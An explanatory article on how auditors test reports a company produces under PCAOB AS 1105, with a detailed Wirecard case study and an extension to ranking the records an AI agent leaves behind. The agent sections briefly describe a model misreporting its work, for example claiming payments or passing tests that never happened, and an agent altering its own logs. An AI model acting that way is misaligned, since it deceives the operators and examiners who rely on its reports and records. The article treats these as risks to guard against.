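# Testing information produced by the audited entity, and how the tests apply to AI agent logs

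## What audit evidence is and who produces it

A financial statement audit is an examination of a company's accounts by an outside accounting firm. The company's managers prepare the financial statements, chiefly a balance sheet, an income statement and a cash flow statement, and the auditor gives a written opinion on whether the statements present the company's finances fairly under the applicable accounting rules. Investors and lenders want that opinion because they cannot inspect the books themselves and managers often have reasons to prefer flattering figures. The auditor aims to give reasonable assurance rather than a guarantee, which means collecting enough suitable evidence to reduce the risk of approving materially wrong statements to an acceptably low level.

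Most audit evidence starts inside the company. A wholesaler may make 300,000 sales in a year, and the only complete list of them is in its own order system. The auditor can gather some evidence without that system, such as by watching staff count the stock or asking a bank to confirm a balance in writing, but each of these covers a small part of the year's business. Even when the auditor writes to customers to confirm their debts, the names usually come from the company's own list of who owes it money. International auditing standards use the term "information produced by the entity" for any report, list or data that the audited company made and gave to its auditor.

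The main US rules on using audit evidence come from the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB). Congress created this private nonprofit corporation in the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal markets regulator, oversees it, appoints its members and approves its budget, according to the government's investor page *Public Company Accounting Oversight Board*. The PCAOB oversees the audits of public companies and of brokers and dealers registered with the SEC. It registers the audit firms, sets their standards and inspects their work. It doesn't normally oversee audits of family firms or charities, whose auditors follow the standards of the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA), the accountants' professional body. Many other countries build on the standards of the International Auditing and Assurance Standards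 Board (IAASB). Australia, for instance, adopts them unless it finds compelling reasons to depart from them.

### Three ways a list can be wrong

Suppose that the wholesaler made three sales in one week of March, and that its system gives the auditor a list with three entries.

| Sale | What happened | Entry in the list |
|---|---|---|
| 101 | $500 | $500 |
| 102 | $1,200 | $1,500 |
| 103 | $300 | none |
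| 104 | no such sale | $800 |

Accuracy means that the details a record gives for each item are correct. The entry for sale 102 is inaccurate because its amount is $300 too high. Completeness means that every item that should be in a record is in it. The record is incomplete because sale 103 took place but has no entry. Occurrence means that every item in a record really happened. Entry 104 fails this test because nobody bought the goods it lists.

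The errors can offset one another. Without the invented sale, the list adds up to $2,000, exactly what the wholesaler sold that week, even though one amount is wrong and one sale is missing. An auditor who compared only the totals would miss both errors.

The PCAOB's *AS 1105*, the standard on audit evidence, applies these ideas both to the financial statements and to each report the company gives the auditor. By presenting the statements as fair, managers make a set of claims that auditors call assertions. These include occurrence, meaning that recorded transactions took place during the period, and completeness, meaning that no transaction that belongs in the statements is missing. A wrong amount comes under a separate assertion called valuation or allocation. For a report from the company, the duty in paragraph .10 covers only accuracy and completeness, so an invented entry has to count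 as an inaccurate one. It is still useful to treat occurrence separately, because invented entries and mistyped amounts have different causes, and because records of actions that never took place are a distinct problem with AI agents.

### Sufficient and appropriate evidence

The PCAOB defines audit evidence in paragraph .02 as all the information, from audit procedures or elsewhere, that the auditor uses to reach the conclusions behind the opinion. This includes information that contradicts the managers' assertions, so a customer's letter disputing sale 102 is evidence, just as a signed delivery note is.

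The IAASB is considering a narrower idea of audit evidence. In August 2026 it published a draft revision of its evidence standard, ISA 500, with comments due by 15 December (IAASB, 2026). According to *IAASB Proposed International Standards on Audit Evidence & Risk Response* (2026), a consultation paper from the Australian standard setter, the AUASB, information would become audit evidence only once the auditor has applied audit procedures to it. The wholesaler's list would therefore not yet be evidence when it arrives in the auditor's inbox.

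Both sets of standards require the auditor to have evidence that is sufficient and appropriate. Sufficiency refers to the quantity of evidence. The auditor needs more evidence where the risk of a material error is higher, and less additional evidence where the evidence already obtained is of better quality. But the PCAOB states in paragraph .05 that more evidence of the same type cannot make up for its poor quality. If the wholesaler's system drops some sales, further extracts from that system will omit them too.

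Appropriateness is the measure of quality, and it has two parts, relevance and reliability. Evidence must have both. Relevance concerns the relation between the evidence and the claim under test, and under paragraph .07 it depends on three features of the auditor's work:

- The design of the procedure, including whether it looks for overstatement or understatement. An auditor who picks entries from the March list and asks for the delivery note behind each can catch the invented sale 104. The same auditor can never catch the missing sale 103 this way, because there is no entry to pick. That takes a start from the delivery notes and a search for the matching entries.
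- Timing. A check on how the order system worked in March is weak evidence about December, particularly if the company changed the software in between.
- The level of detail. A monthly total cannot settle whether the company billed one particular customer correctly.

The reliability of evidence depends on its nature and source and on the circumstances in which the auditor obtained it. Evidence from a knowledgeable source independent of the company is generally more reliable than evidence from inside the company alone. The auditor must therefore test the accuracy and completeness of a company report, or the controls over them, before relying on it.

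Relevance and reliability are separate properties, and evidence can have one without the other. A bank's letter confirming the wholesaler's cash balance may be highly reliable but have no bearing on whether sale 103 is missing from the list. The list bears directly on that question but may be too unreliable to serve as proof.

### What an AI agent leaves behind

An AI agent is a system in which a language model, a program that produces text in response to text, can also take actions. The model cannot open a file or pay a bill on its own. It writes a request in a set format, and a second piece of software, the harness, carries it out. These requests, such as to search a database, send an email or run a command, are called tool calls. The harness runs the model, performs its tool calls and returns the results to the model as new text, repeating this until the model produces a closing message.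 The harness usually writes the log as well. The operator is the organisation that deploys the agent and holds its logs.

Suppose the wholesaler uses an agent to process supplier invoices. The harness gives the model an invoice, and the model requests purchase order 7731. The harness fetches it from the order database. The model compares the two amounts and requests a ledger entry, which the harness makes. At the end of the day, the model writes that it has processed 212 invoices and held three for a person to review. *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) lists deleting files, sending messages and issuing payments among the things that agents built on language models do, and argues that once a system can act outside itself, its failures are no longer limited to bad text.

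A day's run leaves three kinds of material with different authors. The agent log is the record of model messages, tool calls and tool results that the harness writes during the run. The agent report is the model's own account of its work, here the message about 212 invoices. The third kind is outside information that passed through the agent, such as a supplier's invoice or a bank statement that the harness downloaded at the model's request. A supplier or a bank wrote the original, but the examiner sees whatever copy the harness kept or, worse, a version that the model retyped or shortened.

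One log file can contain all three. Its last message is normally the closing report, and its tool results may include the whole text of a supplier's invoice. An examiner therefore has to identify the author of each entry. If the model writes that it has checked order 7731, that entry is evidence that the model wrote the sentence. The evidence of the check is the tool call that fetched the order and its result, which the harness recorded. A bank balance in a tool result is evidence from the bank, provided that nothing altered it on the way. US auditors now have a separate rule for electronic information that a company received from outside and passed on. The rule is paragraph .10A of AS 1105, which took effect for fiscal years beginning on or after 15 December 2025, as the Journal of Accountancy's *PCAOB publishes guidance related to Audit Evidence amendments* notes.

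### Where the audit rules apply as written, and where they serve as a model

Suppose the wholesaler's agent compiles a list of all unpaid supplier invoices at year end, and the outside auditor uses it to test how much the company owes. The list is information produced by the company, so AS 1105 applies as written. Under paragraph .10, the auditor must test the list's accuracy and completeness, or the controls over them, and must judge whether the list is precise and detailed enough for the purpose. These requirements are the same whether a clerk, a spreadsheet formula or a language model compiled the list.

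The auditor can also use the agent log to test a control. If the company relies on the agent to approve payments below some limit, the approval is a control, and the auditor may want to see that it worked. The PCAOB gives inspecting records for evidence of authorisation as an example of how to test a control, and the log is the obvious record to inspect for an agent's approvals. Because the company produces the log, the auditor has the same duty to test it.

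Standard setters have so far added little that is specific to agents. The late November 2026 version of the PCAOB's *Standard-Setting, Research, Rulemaking, and Related Activities* lists staff guidance still to be developed on how a company's use of "super intelligence" in financial reporting affects its audit, and on auditors' own use of it. The agenda does not define the term, which seems to mean artificial intelligence in general. In its August draft, the IAASB deliberately chose principles over rules for particular technologies. Its earlier *Catalog of Issues and Possible Actions* (2025) records a suggestion by some stakeholders that auditors may need technology of their own to respond to the risks where companies use artificial intelligence in their reporting. The catalog also lists, as a low-priority question for further information gathering, whether emerging technologies in companies'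 reporting will create new difficulties for auditors.

Much of the other recent guidance covers the auditor's own tools, not information the audited entity produces. The IAASB's first guide on AI-enabled tools, which ISCA's *International News* dates to 11 November 2026, helps audit firms control the quality of the software they use; the IAASB's *Technology and the Future of Audit and Assurance* schedules the remaining parts for 2027. Britain's Financial Reporting Council has issued guidance for audit firms on generative and agentic AI in audit work, which ACCA's *FRC guidance on AI tools in audit engagements* describes as the first from any audit regulator. Going by headlines in the Journal of Accountancy, the AICPA has published a practice aid on AI for auditors and joined in an offering that gives assurance on AI systems and agents. Assurance on an agent is more relevant, but an opinion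 that the agent works properly does not test the particular list it produced in December. For now, an auditor who receives such a list has to work out how to apply the general rule in paragraph .10.

Most people who read agent logs are not auditing financial statements. A programmer reads a coding agent's log to find out whether the tests that the agent reported as passing ever ran. A regulator may want to know what an agent did with personal data. Nian and colleagues describe a company's agent that reads customer records, queries an outside service and sends an email for a member of staff. The next day, the recipient complains that the email disclosed something it should not have. Investigators want to know what happened, whether the agent followed the company's policy, and who or what was responsible. AS 1105 does not bind any of these readers, but they can use its questions, some of them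 almost unchanged. For example, Nian and colleagues propose an "action coverage rate", the share of policy-relevant actions that appear in the record, which is nearly the same as completeness.

In a financial audit, the accounting framework supplies both the criteria and the company's assertions. Someone reading an AI agent's log must first state what claim the log is meant to support. For Nian and colleagues, the claim is that the agent followed a stated policy, such as a rule that a certain tool needs the user's approval beforehand. Their three possible verdicts are that the agent complied, that it violated the policy, or that the record is insufficient to decide. They prove that if a policy depends on a field missing from all the relevant entries, adding more entries cannot settle the question. For example, a log of ten thousand payments with no field for the approver leaves the approval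 rule undecided for every payment.

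## Why evidence from outside the company ranks higher

An auditor checking sale 101, the $500 sale in the wholesaler's March list, might have a printout from the wholesaler's own order system and a letter that the customer mailed to the auditor's office. Both show the same date and amount. Auditors give the letter more weight, based on the general rules in paragraph .08 of AS 1105.

### The four general rules

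The PCAOB introduces the rules with the words "In general" and then makes four comparisons:

- Knowledgeable, independent sources rank above the company's own, as already mentioned. A source needs both qualities. The customer knows what it ordered, while the shop next door is just as independent but knows nothing about the sale.
- Information that the company produced is more reliable when the company's controls over it are effective. A control might be a limit on who can change a recorded price. The same rule covers electronic information that the company received from outside and passed on.
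- Evidence that the auditor obtains directly is more reliable than evidence that arrives indirectly. If the customer gives its letter to the wholesaler's sales manager to pass on, the manager has a chance to alter or lose it.
- Original documents are more reliable than photocopies, scans and other conversions, whose reliability depends on the controls over the conversion.

PCAOB's *Amendments Related to Aspects of Designing and Performing Audit Procedures* (2024) explains that these rules are examples of factors that may affect reliability, so they are not a fixed scale. The board gave this explanation when it last revised the paragraph and left the rule about originals unchanged. Some commenters had objected that the rule was outdated, because a customer's computer can place an order directly in the company's system without any original document. The amendments also explain that effective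 controls make information more reliable, but that an auditor can find information reliable without having tested them.

The rules can also conflict. An aggregator of social media posts is independent of the wholesaler, and the auditor can download its data directly, yet its figures on customer demand may be less reliable than the wholesaler's well-controlled sales records. In *Evaluating Relevance and Reliability of Audit Evidence Obtained From External Sources* (2021), the PCAOB's staff recommend weighing the factors together. They add several that paragraph .08 leaves out, including the source's expertise, whether a regulator oversees it, and whether it originated the data or collected them from others, which matters because each extra processing step can introduce errors.

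### The reason in probabilities

A record supports a claim to the extent that the record would probably look different if the claim were false. Statisticians measure this with the likelihood ratio, which is the chance of finding the record if the claim is true, divided by the chance of finding it if the claim is false. After seeing the record, the auditor multiplies the earlier odds that the claim is true by this ratio to get the new odds, so a ratio of 1 leaves them unchanged.

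The following figures are invented for illustration. Suppose the wholesaler's managers claim 100 sales, and the auditor starts with even odds that each is real, so about 50 are. The order system has an entry for 98% of real sales. It also has an entry for 60% of the sales that never took place, because the staff who type the entries earn commission on them. The auditor will then find entries for about 49 real sales and 30 false ones, so a sale with an entry has about a 62% chance of being real (49 out of 79).

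Suppose the auditor writes to the customers instead. Customers confirm 98% of real sales and, by mistake, 2% of false ones. If 50 sales are real and 50 are false, customers confirm 49 real sales and one false one, so a confirmed sale is real 98% of the time.

The two sources do equally well on real sales and differ only on false ones. The rules in paragraph .08 can all be read as ways to make a source less likely to support a false sale. An independent customer has no commission to earn, and nobody at the wholesaler can change a letter that goes straight to the auditor. Controls can do much the same for an internal record. If a second employee matches every entry to a signed delivery note, false entries might fall from 60% to 10%.

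| Record (illustrative figures) | Chance of entry if sale is real | Chance of entry if sale is false | Belief, starting from 50% | Belief, starting from 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Order system, no controls | 0.98 | 0.60 | 62% | 15% |
| Order system, effective controls | 0.98 | 0.10 | 91% | 52% |
| Customer's letter to the auditor | 0.98 | 0.02 | 98% | 84% |

The last column is for an auditor who already suspects that most of the claimed sales are false. For this auditor, even the customer's letter leaves a 16% chance of error, which is one reason the PCAOB asks for more evidence as the risk rises.

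An internal record can be strong evidence when it goes against the company. Say the managers claim a sale, but the order system has no entry for it. If entries are missing for 2% of real sales and 40% of false ones, the auditor's estimate of the chance that the sale is real drops from 50% to about 5%.

The same arithmetic shows why a second report may add nothing. Suppose the wholesaler also hands over a monthly revenue report, which its software builds from the order entries. Once an entry for the sale exists, the sale has a 100% chance of appearing in the revenue report whether or not it took place, so the ratio is 1 and belief stays at 62%. An auditor who mistook the report for new evidence and multiplied by the first ratio again would arrive at 73%. Repeating the mistake with ten such reports would raise belief to 99%.

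This is the reasoning behind paragraph .05 and its rule about more evidence of the same type, but "type" is a rough guide. The important question is whether two records can go wrong for the same reason. A mileage log kept by the wholesaler's drivers is also internal, but if the sales staff cannot write in it, a matching delivery adds evidence.

### What happened at Wirecard

The 2% in the example allows for honest mistakes, but not for a customer who lies to help the company or a letter that the company itself wrote. Both happened at Wirecard, a German payments company that collapsed in June 2020 after disclosing that €1.9 billion of its cash probably did not exist. The missing sum was about a quarter of its balance sheet, according to Boursorama's *Scandale Wirecard : jugement attendu le 14 janvier*.

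Wirecard claimed to keep the cash in escrow accounts in Asia, where a trustee holds money on behalf of others. In February 2016, Wirecard's auditor, EY, asked the trustee at the time to confirm the balances. The trustee was Citadelle Corporate Services, a small Singapore firm. This formally met the rules, since EY wrote directly to an outside party that should have known the balances.

According to *EY came close to uncovering Wirecard fraud in 2016* (2023), a Financial Times report carried by The Irish Times, a Citadelle director told EY in writing that the firm held no Wirecard money at the end of 2015. This was correct, but Wirecard's accounts showed about €150 million there. EY asked Wirecard to clarify. The company's head of accounting, Stephan von Erffa, replied that the trustee had meant only "direct cash" and not "trustee cash", and that a second confirmation would surely follow.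 Citadelle sent one the same day.

Wirecard's chief operating officer, Jan Marsalek, sent the Citadelle director R. Shanmugaratnam draft wording for the confirmations, according to court documents described in The Straits Times' *Jail for Singaporean, Briton over offences linked to Wirecard*. Shanmugaratnam put the wording on Citadelle's letterhead and emailed three letters to EY. The Singapore Police Force's *Two Individuals Convicted And Sentenced For Falsification Of Accounts* (2026) reports that he had issued 13 such letters by April 2018, covering more than €1.1 billion. The court found that he did this to keep up a business relationship with Wirecard's executives and an associate of theirs. In January 2026 it sentenced him to ten years in prison, and he has indicated that he will appeal.

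EY therefore had letters that came to it directly from outside, but their contents were Wirecard's own. EY was about as likely to receive them whether or not the money existed, so their likelihood ratio was close to 1. The first reply was much better evidence, because a trustee holding €150 million for a client is very unlikely to write that it holds nothing. AS 1105 is a US standard and Wirecard was a German company, but two of its paragraphs apply well here. Under paragraph .29, an auditor whose sources conflict should perform the procedures needed to resolve the matter. Under the note to paragraph .17, inquiry of company staff is not sufficient evidence by itself for a relevant assertion. Von Erffa's email was an answer from the staff of the company whose claim EY was testing.

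The obvious next step was to ask OCBC, the bank where Citadelle supposedly kept the money. OCBC later said that neither Wirecard nor the trustee had ever held an escrow account there (Kahn, 2020, *If Ernst & Young auditors had done this one thing*). EY has cited Singapore's bank secrecy laws and said that the law required it to rely on the trustee. Bank secrecy is a real obstacle, but an account holder can usually permit its bank to answer an auditor, and the trustee's refusal to do so would also have been informative.

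Some of the later documents were forgeries. Oliver Bellenhaus, a former Wirecard manager and the main prosecution witness, told a Munich court that he made fake bank statements and balance confirmations in Citadelle's name, which Citadelle then sent to EY. He is a defendant and may gain from cooperating, but the Singapore convictions support the outline of his account. finanzen.at's *Wirecard* (2026) reports that he has largely confirmed the charges, while von Erffa denies complicity. The court expects to give its verdict on 14 January 2027.

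Under paragraph .09 of AS 1105, auditors are not expected to be experts in document authentication. But if conditions indicate that a document may not be authentic, or that someone has changed its terms without telling the auditor, the auditor should change the planned procedures or add new ones, and consider how the doubt affects the rest of the audit. This duty depends on noticing the conditions, and a good forgery may look authentic. But an auditor needs no expertise in paper or signatures to see a warning when a trustee reverses its position within days, after the client has promised that it will.

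In 2019 Wirecard said that the money had moved to two banks in the Philippines. This time EY asked the banks. One of them, the Bank of the Philippine Islands, replied that the certificate was "bogus", its president told the Inquirer (*BPI, BDO*, 2020). A document from inside a bank may still be unauthorized. Accountancy Age's *EY's Wirecard audit exposes potential fraud* (2020) cites a Reuters report that the other bank, BDO, told the central bank that one of its own marketing officers had forged a certificate. Brian Fox, a former accountant quoted by Kahn, sees this as a common pattern. A bribed insider rarely has the authority to confirm balances, so the company has to direct the auditor's request to that person. In the Parmalat fraud of 2003, the Italian food company gave its auditors an address that belonged to one of its lawyers. Fox founded a company that sells electronic confirmations,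 so he has a commercial interest in the point, but he recommends an inexpensive remedy, which is for auditors to find the bank's address independently.

Outside sources can also be wrong through carelessness. Another Singapore director, Shanmugaratnam's brother, pleaded guilty to failing to use reasonable diligence when he signed letters to Wirecard, and was jailed for four weeks (Singapore Police Force, *Director Convicted And Jailed Four Weeks For Failing To Use Reasonable Diligence*, 2024).

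The illustrative figures can be adjusted to include this risk. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the company controls the outside party, and that a party under its control always confirms. The chance of a confirmation for a false claim then rises from 2% to about 12%, and the auditor's belief after one letter falls from 98% to 89%. More letters from the same party don't remove the risk, because if the company controls the trustee, all 13 letters will agree. Their combined likelihood ratio therefore can't exceed 10, and a higher ratio would require a source the company doesn't control. The PCAOB staff similarly warn that a source the company can influence, directly or indirectly, may be less reliable than an independent one.

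### Ranking the records of an agent's payment

Suppose the wholesaler now lets its invoice agent pay suppliers, and somebody claims that the agent paid $1,200 against purchase order 7731 on 3 March. The model requests the payment, and the harness sends the request to a payment gateway, a separate program run by the operator that checks each request and forwards it to the bank. The bank's reply returns by the same route, and the model reads it and writes its closing report. AS 1105 does not rank records like these, but its general rules suggest an order. As evidence of whether the supplier got the money, the bank's record is strongest, followed by the operator's gateway log, the agent log and the agent report.

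The bank's record ranks highest because the bank moved the money and neither the agent nor the operator can edit its books. A bank also loses money when its records are wrong, and regulators inspect it. But the examiner has to get the record directly from the bank. A statement that the operator downloaded and forwarded is weaker because someone could have changed it, and Wirecard's auditors reviewed many statements that no bank had issued. The bank's record may also lack detail. If the wholesaler pays its suppliers in one daily batch, the bank may show a single debit of $48,000, with no way to tell whether it included order 7731.

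The gateway log comes next. The gateway records every request that passes through it, regardless of what the model reports, so if the model reports a payment it never requested, the log has no entry for it. But the log belongs to the operator, so its rank depends on whom the examiner has reason to doubt. If the examiner suspects that the agent made a mistake or misreported its work, the gateway log may be nearly as good as the bank's record. If the examiner suspects that the operator's managers are inventing payments, the log is one more internal record, and only the controls over it can raise its rank. It would rank below the agent log if the agent had a password that let it edit the gateway's entries. If the agent has another route to the bank, a missing entry is weak evidence that no payment was made.

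The agent log ranks lower because the harness that writes it is part of the system under examination. Its entries for tool calls are still much better evidence than the model's own statements, since ordinary software writes them as the calls happen. But they can be wrong in ways that a gateway's entries usually cannot. For example, a test setting may make the harness return a simulated reply from the bank, or the agent may be able to run commands on the computer that stores the log and change it. Sending each entry immediately to a store that the agent cannot reach would raise the log's rank, perhaps to that of the gateway's log. A log kept in the agent's own working folder deserves a lower rank.

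The agent's report ranks last because the model can write "I paid the invoice for order 7731" whether or not it requested the payment. How often models do this has to be measured. The nearest equivalent in auditing is asking an employee, known as inquiry, and the PCAOB does not let an auditor base a conclusion on inquiry alone. Asking the model again doesn't help, because the second answer comes from the same source, often with the first answer in its context. The report deserves more weight when it goes against what the agent was supposed to achieve. If the model writes that the payment failed, the examiner should take that seriously for the same reason EY should have taken Citadelle's first reply seriously. A total in the report also deserves more trust if ordinary software calculated it from the bank's records and the model only copied it.

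The ranking depends on the question. The bank's record shows a payment made with the wholesaler's credentials, and it would be identical if a clerk had made the payment. To find out whether the agent requested the payment, the examiner needs the gateway log if each agent has its own credentials, and otherwise the agent log. The agent log may be the only evidence of which invoice the model had read beforehand.

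Records can also agree because they share a source. Suppose the bank accepts the transfer on 3 March and rejects it the next morning because the supplier's account has closed. The gateway log has an entry marked "accepted". The harness copies that reply into the agent log, and the model reads it there and reports the invoice as paid. The three records agree, but they provide only one piece of evidence about whether the money arrived, because the agent log and the agent report are both based on the gateway's reply. Only the bank's statement for 4 March shows the money coming back.

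## How auditors test a report from the company's own system

At year end, the wholesaler's auditor needs to know how much customers owe and how much of it they will probably never pay. The main evidence for both is a list of unpaid invoices from the wholesaler's own system.

### What paragraph .10 requires

Under paragraph .10 of the PCAOB's AS 1105, the auditor must test either the list's accuracy and completeness or the controls over them, including IT general controls and automated application controls where these apply. Either way, the auditor must also judge whether the list is precise and detailed enough. An auditor who checks every amount on the list but does nothing to find out whether invoices are missing has not met the requirement, because it covers completeness as well as accuracy.

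How much detail the auditor needs depends on how the report will be used. If the wholesaler supplies one total per customer, that is enough for a letter asking a customer whether it owes $84,000. To estimate bad debts, the auditor needs every invoice and its date, because the total doesn't show how long each part of the $84,000 has been outstanding.

Paragraph 9 of ISA 500 has a similar rule. The Australian version, from the AUASB, requires the auditor to evaluate whether the information is "sufficiently reliable for the auditor's purposes", including its accuracy, completeness, precision and detail as the circumstances require. This rule still applies because the IAASB (2026) doesn't plan to finish revising ISA 500 until the fourth quarter of 2027.

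### The parts of a report

A system report is the result of running a set of instructions on a database, and it has three parts. The source data are the stored records, here one for each invoice, with its number, customer, amount, date and payment status. The logic is the set of instructions, usually called a query, that selects records and calculates totals or ages from them. The parameters are the values a user enters before running the report, such as the year-end date and the branches to include.

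Each part can be wrong even when the others are right. *IT Audit Considerations for Information Produced by the Entity (IPE)*, a guide from the accounting firm BDO, warns that incorrect query criteria or logic can exclude or misrepresent data that are correct in the system. A person can also alter the finished file before it reaches the auditor.

| Where the error is | Example | Procedure that can find it |
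|---|---|---|
| Source data | A clerk types $1,500 instead of $1,200, or never enters the invoice | Tracing between the list and independent documents |
| Logic | The query skips customers who have no sales region | Reading the query, or writing a separate one and comparing results |
| Parameters | The user runs the report for November, or leaves out a branch | Inspecting the date and filter settings |
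| Finished file | Someone deletes rows from the spreadsheet | Comparing row counts and totals with the system, or rerunning the report |

Auditors usually start by checking that the list's total matches the balance in the general ledger, the company's main accounting record. If customers owe $5,000,000 according to the ledger and the list adds up to $4,700,000, the auditor has to explain the $300,000 difference. The cause might be a missing branch, a wrong date or a query that skips some customers.

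The comparison also guards against a company that hides false entries by leaving them off the list. PCAOB's *Inspection Observations Related to Auditor Use of Data and Reports* (2024), a staff report, gives the example of a list of the year's additions to fixed assets, such as buildings and machines. If the auditor does not test whether the list is complete, invented additions may escape the detailed tests. If a company records a machine that it never bought and then omits it from the list, the auditor cannot pick it for inspection. Completeness therefore means both that the list contains everything in the ledger, including anything false, and that the ledger contains everything that happened. Comparing the totals tests only the list against the ledger, so it does not catch an invoice that nobody entered.

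In recalculation, the auditor adds up the amounts again and works out each invoice's age from its date. This can reveal a broken formula, but it doesn't check whether the amounts and dates are correct.

Rerunning the report can reveal changes someone made to the file after it was produced. Armanino, an accounting and consulting firm, recommends a rerun when the reviewer cannot get a screenshot to compare with the extract. The rerun should match the original, but a match doesn't show that the query's logic is correct. If the query wrongly skips a group of customers, it will skip them again. To test the logic, the auditor can write a separate query on the same stored records and investigate any differences.

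A rerun can also give a different result if the data have changed since the original report. By 20 January, some customers will have paid their December invoices, so a new list of unpaid invoices will omit those invoices unless the system can show what was unpaid on 31 December. KPMG's *IPE audits and inspections* (2023) reports a client survey in which 33% cited difficulty in testing because of complex reports, changing system data or a lack of access to the parameters and logic.

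Reading the query can reveal errors that checking totals would miss, such as a formula that counts days from the wrong date. Singleton (2014), in *What Every IT Auditor Should Know About Computer-generated Reports*, recommends examining the report's settings, especially for queries and custom reports, and testing how the company manages changes to them. He also advises checking that the report reads the right data file, since a correct query can still be run on last year's file or a test copy. The accounting firm Schneider Downs tells auditors always to obtain the input parameters or screenshots of the query, along with the date of the last change and the name of the person who made it. The date matters because an October test is weak evidence about the year-end list if someone edited the report on 28 December.

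Parameters are easier to inspect, but a filter that looks reasonable can exclude items that belong in the report. A payroll report limited to current employees leaves out anyone who left in November, although the company paid them for most of the year. A screenshot of the settings helps, but the company produces that too. The auditor learns more by watching an employee run the report, which shows both the settings and the resulting file. A row count will reveal deleted rows but not altered amounts. An altered amount will change the total unless another change offsets it.

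### The direction of a test

As with the list of March sales, auditors test occurrence and accuracy by tracing entries back to documents, and completeness by tracing documents into the list. *Assessing Data Reliability* (2019), a guide from the Government Accountability Office, the audit agency of the US Congress, gives the same advice for government data. It recommends tracing from source documents to the database if auditors are worried about missing records, and from the database to the documents if they are worried about ineligible or wrongly entered ones.

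Extra testing of a report's accuracy cannot replace testing its completeness, or vice versa. Singleton describes auditors who are unsure of a list of customer debts and compensate by confirming a high percentage of them, perhaps 80%. He points out that this tests the list's accuracy but not its completeness, even if they confirm every debt on it.

The starting documents must also be independent of the list. Suppose the wholesaler's order system produces both the delivery notes and the list of invoices. If a driver delivers goods that nobody entered in the system, the delivery has neither a note nor an invoice, so tracing notes to invoices will not reveal the error. The bank statement is a better starting point in that case. If a customer pays $9,000 in January for goods received in December, and the year-end list has no such invoice, the auditor has found a missing item. Singleton suggests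 checking these later payments as an alternative to confirmation letters when the auditor cannot get enough assurance about the list.

Sometimes there are no separate documents, as when a customer orders through a website and the order exists only as a record in the wholesaler's database. GAO notes that auditors may then have to rely more on data tests and on the system's controls. It suggests looking for duplicate records, missing values, invalid identifiers, and dates that are out of range or in an illogical order. Such tests are easy to run on a whole file, but they only find entries that break a rule or look odd, so an invented order with a plausible amount and date will pass.

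Which direction matters more depends on the likely error. Managers who want to flatter the accounts may list customer debts that do not exist, so tracing from the list to documents is essential. They may also leave out some of the debts the company owes its suppliers, so the auditor needs to start from suppliers' invoices and later payments and look for them in the list of supplier debts.

### An invoice list that agrees with the ledger but is still wrong

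Suppose the wholesaler's list of unpaid invoices totals $5,000,000 and agrees with the ledger. The company expects to lose half of any debt more than 90 days old and nothing on newer debts, so it records an allowance of 50% of the older debts. An allowance is an estimate of the debts that customers will not pay, and it reduces both the value of the debts in the balance sheet and the profit for the year.

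During the autumn, several customers claimed that they had never received their invoices, and the wholesaler reissued them. When a clerk reissues an invoice, the system replaces the original date with the new one. Invoice 2217, for example, is for $40,000 of goods that the wholesaler delivered and billed on 12 June, and a clerk reissued it on 5 December. On 31 December the list shows the invoice as 26 days old, but the debt is 202 days old. Invoices worth $200,000 have this fault.

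| | Company's list | Using original dates |
|---|---|---|
| 90 days old or less | $4,400,000 | $4,200,000 |
| More than 90 days old | $600,000 | $800,000 |
| Total | $5,000,000 | $5,000,000 |
| Allowance (50% of the overdue group) | $300,000 | $400,000 |

The expected loss is $100,000 too low, so the year's profit is $100,000 too high before tax. The list is complete and every amount is correct, which explains why so many tests fail to find the error:

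- Agreeing the total to the ledger fails because moving an invoice between age groups leaves the total at $5,000,000.
- Recalculation fails because the two groups add up correctly and there are 26 days between 5 December and 31 December.
- Rerunning the report, or writing a separate query, fails because both use the dates stored in the system.
- Checking the parameters and the formula fails because the year-end date is right and the formula correctly counts days from the stored date. An auditor reading the query would have to ask what happens to that date when a clerk reissues an invoice.
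- A letter asking a customer whether it owes $40,000 fails because the customer does owe it.
- Tracing delivery notes into the list fails if the auditor only checks that each delivery has an invoice, because invoice 2217 is there.

Auditors can find the error by tracing dates from the list back to documents, but only if they check the right document. The wholesaler's file copy of invoice 2217 may be the reissued one, dated 5 December, which matches the list. The signed delivery note from June would reveal the discrepancy.

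The auditor also has to sample from the right group. An auditor worried about bad debts might pick invoices from the overdue group, where every date is correct. The misdated invoices are all in the newer group and make up only about 4.5% of its value ($200,000 of $4,400,000), so a small sample from that group could easily miss them.

Two data tests may find reissued invoices faster. If the wholesaler numbers its invoices in order, invoice 2217 stands out because it has a December date, while 2216 and 2218 have June dates. GAO suggests looking for this kind of illogical date order, and a computer can check the whole list for it. The test would not work if the system gave reissued invoices new numbers. The auditor can also compare the list with an earlier one. Invoice 2217 was 141 days old at the end of October, so it can't be 26 days old two months later.

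The company's own review may miss the error as well. If the finance manager agrees the list to the ledger every month, that control catches missing invoices and wrong amounts but not wrong dates. The PCAOB's *Considerations for Audits of Internal Control over Financial Reporting* (2013), a staff alert to auditors, similarly notes that a control designed to detect errors in the recorded amounts customers owe may not be precise enough to detect errors in the valuation of overdue debts.

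The list therefore supports the $5,000,000 total but not the allowance. GAO similarly tells auditors to judge data by their intended use, and it recognizes that some parts of a dataset may be reliable enough while others are not. The auditor could ask the wholesaler to identify every reissued invoice, then test whether that set is complete and recalculate the allowance with the original dates.

### When to test the controls instead

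Auditors divide the controls in computer systems into general controls and application controls. GAO defines general controls as policies and procedures that apply to all or a large part of an organisation's systems. They include limits on who can log in and rules for changing software. For example, the wholesaler might stop programmers from changing a live report until a second person has tested and approved the change.

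Application controls are built into a particular program and cover the input, processing and output of data. The order system might reject a second invoice for the same delivery, which supports occurrence, or block the closing of the day's work while any delivery has no invoice, which supports completeness.

Software applies the same rule to every invoice, so an auditor can test an automated control on a few cases of each type and expect the same result for the rest of the year. This holds only if nobody changed the program, and the auditor needs the general controls to support that assumption.

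GAO's third group is user controls, which are checks by people, such as a clerk following up a list of rejected orders. These checks often depend on reports from the system. If the list of rejected orders is incomplete, even a diligent clerk will miss some. The 2013 PCAOB alert therefore tells auditors to also test the controls over the report when they rely on a user control that uses it.

Testing controls takes more time at the start, but the auditor can reuse the result for many reports. In an invented example, testing a report directly takes 10 hours. Testing the general controls over the system takes 120 hours, and each report then needs 2 more hours of work. For five reports, direct testing takes 50 hours and relying on the controls takes 130. The two approaches break even at 15 reports, and by 30 reports relying on the controls saves 120 hours. GAO similarly says that assessing a system's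 controls takes more resources and technical help, but may be more efficient when auditors will use the data in several audits.

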